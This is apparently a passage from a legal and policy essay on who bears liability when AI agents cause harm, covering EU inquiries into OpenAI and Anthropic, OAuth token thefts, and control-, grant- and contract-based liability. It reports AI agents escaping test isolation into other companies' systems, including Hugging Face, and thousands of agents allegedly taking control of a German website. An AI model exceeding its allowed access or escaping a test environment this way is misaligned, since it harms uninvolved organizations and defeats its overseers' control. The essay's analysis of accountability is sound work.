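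*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a December 4 Bloomberg report, which cited people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had entered any organizations based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

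Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can answer that they meant to test in isolation, but it would be odd if a test that escaped into other companies' systems had fewer legal consequences than one openly planned there.

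The two models in OpenAI's test may also differ in legal status. Axios and ThaiCERT describe only one as internal or unreleased. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption would be harder to apply to it if OpenAI had already put it on the market.

The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) says that OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about an earlier case, from May, in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly took control of a German website. The Commission's spokesperson said it was in close contact with the company. A regulator can therefore know more than the public, and a company may meet its duty to report without fully explaining the incident in public.

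### Who holds the evidence

Each of these disputes depends on records that mostly belong to the defendants. Surapani and colleagues set three conditions for trustworthy agents: someone must be able to trace an agent's action to a person, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and challenge it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably met all three from start to finish.

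A's customers start with almost no records. A can show that B's application downloaded the data, and P can show the address the request came from, but only B may be able to show how the thief got the tokens. If B kept too few logs, which users of Context.ai or Gainsight might worry about, nobody can prove how the theft happened. The case may then depend on who has the burden of proof. The GDPR requires the controller to prove that its security was adequate, so missing records weaken A's defense. In a US negligence case, the claimant usually has to prove carelessness, so the missing records may help B, unless a court penalizes B for destroying records it should have kept.

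BTW Media makes a similar point about Microsoft's stolen signing key. Customers could examine their own mail logs but had to rely on Microsoft for evidence about its key and internal checks. In an official inquiry, the Review Board could question the company and found that the intrusion was preventable, but it did not award compensation, so a customer would still have had to use its findings to bring a legal claim.

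### Responsibility that follows control

BTW Media argues that the company in control of the infrastructure should be held accountable for its failures. Microsoft's customers could not replace its signing key or repair the faulty check. CISA and the FBI said at the time that Microsoft was responsible for containing the intrusion because the affected systems were in its cloud. Making the controlling company pay gives it a reason to fix the problem before an attack, and no one else can fix it. The principle also applies to the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI ran the agent and its test environment, and the victims had no control over either.

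Placing liability on whichever company could have stopped the harm works less well when control is divided. In the Drift thefts, Salesloft, Salesforce and some of the customers each had some control over how the tokens could be used, so this rule would make all of them liable. Claimants would probably sue Salesforce, since it had the most money.

A platform that had to pay for every vendor's mistakes would also have a reason to keep vendors out, including its competitors. According to Jones Day, Perplexity says Amazon's suit is meant to suppress a product that threatens Amazon's advertising. Amazon says it wants agents to operate openly. Liability for agents' mistakes would give any platform a respectable reason to refuse agents, whatever its real motive.

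### Responsibility that falls on whoever granted access

A delegation chain begins when someone grants an application access. That person or company chose the tool, expected to benefit from it and could have given it less access. At Vercel, nobody outside the company could have stopped the employee from clicking "Allow All". Holding A responsible for what it grants would encourage it to restrict consent, review old grants and cancel those it no longer needs. It would also give A's customers a single company to sue, one they already know.

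The Ninth Circuit panel adopted the view that the user does the accessing partly to avoid punishing users, so it supports this position less than it might seem to. The employee in the pump example saw a list of permissions. She couldn't inspect B's token store, predict what the agent would do with a stranger's email or see which other agents it would contact. Blaming her, or even A, for everything that follows would put the most risk on the party with the least information. B could then sell an agent that asked for far more access than it needed, and leave its customers to pay if someone stole the tokens.

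The principle also does not cover cases where the affected organization never granted access. Hugging Face had not authorized OpenAI's agent, and the organizations whose mail intruders read in 2023 had not approved the forged tokens.

### Responsibility shared by contract

Companies often know more about their own risks than legislatures do. A bank and a flower shop may use the same agent, but a contract lets the bank pay more for a higher liability cap, faster warnings and the right to inspect the provider's records. Contracts can also require the provider to carry insurance and pass the same terms to its own suppliers. Companies can change contracts in weeks, whereas the EU agreed its revised product liability rules almost 40 years after the original ones. For a service like Amazon, terms of use may currently be the clearest way to tell agents and their makers what it will accept.

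The weakness of this approach is that the people harmed are often not party to the contract. A's customers never agreed to B's cap and couldn't have negotiated it even if they had known about it. Smaller businesses have similarly little power to negotiate a large vendor's standard terms. A promise to pay $500,000 to each of 300 customers is also worth little if the vendor would go bankrupt after paying the first 24.

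For the pump example, the best arrangement would combine parts of all three. A's customers should be able to recover their losses from A, because A is the company they know and gave their data to. A should then recover from B and P according to what each controlled, and bear a larger share itself if it gave the agent more access than the job required. Contracts could adjust those shares between the companies but not reduce what the customers receive. EU data protection law already comes close to this for personal data. US law gives the customers much less certainty, and neither system offers much help to a business that loses trade secrets or working hours because of a company it never chose.

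B would still be unable to pay. A could require B to carry insurance against losses to all of B's customers at once, which would mean $150 million of cover in the earlier example. A vendor with $12 million in revenue might not be able to afford the premium. It could lower the premium by storing fewer tokens, asking for narrower access and letting tokens expire sooner, since each would reduce what an insurer might have to pay.
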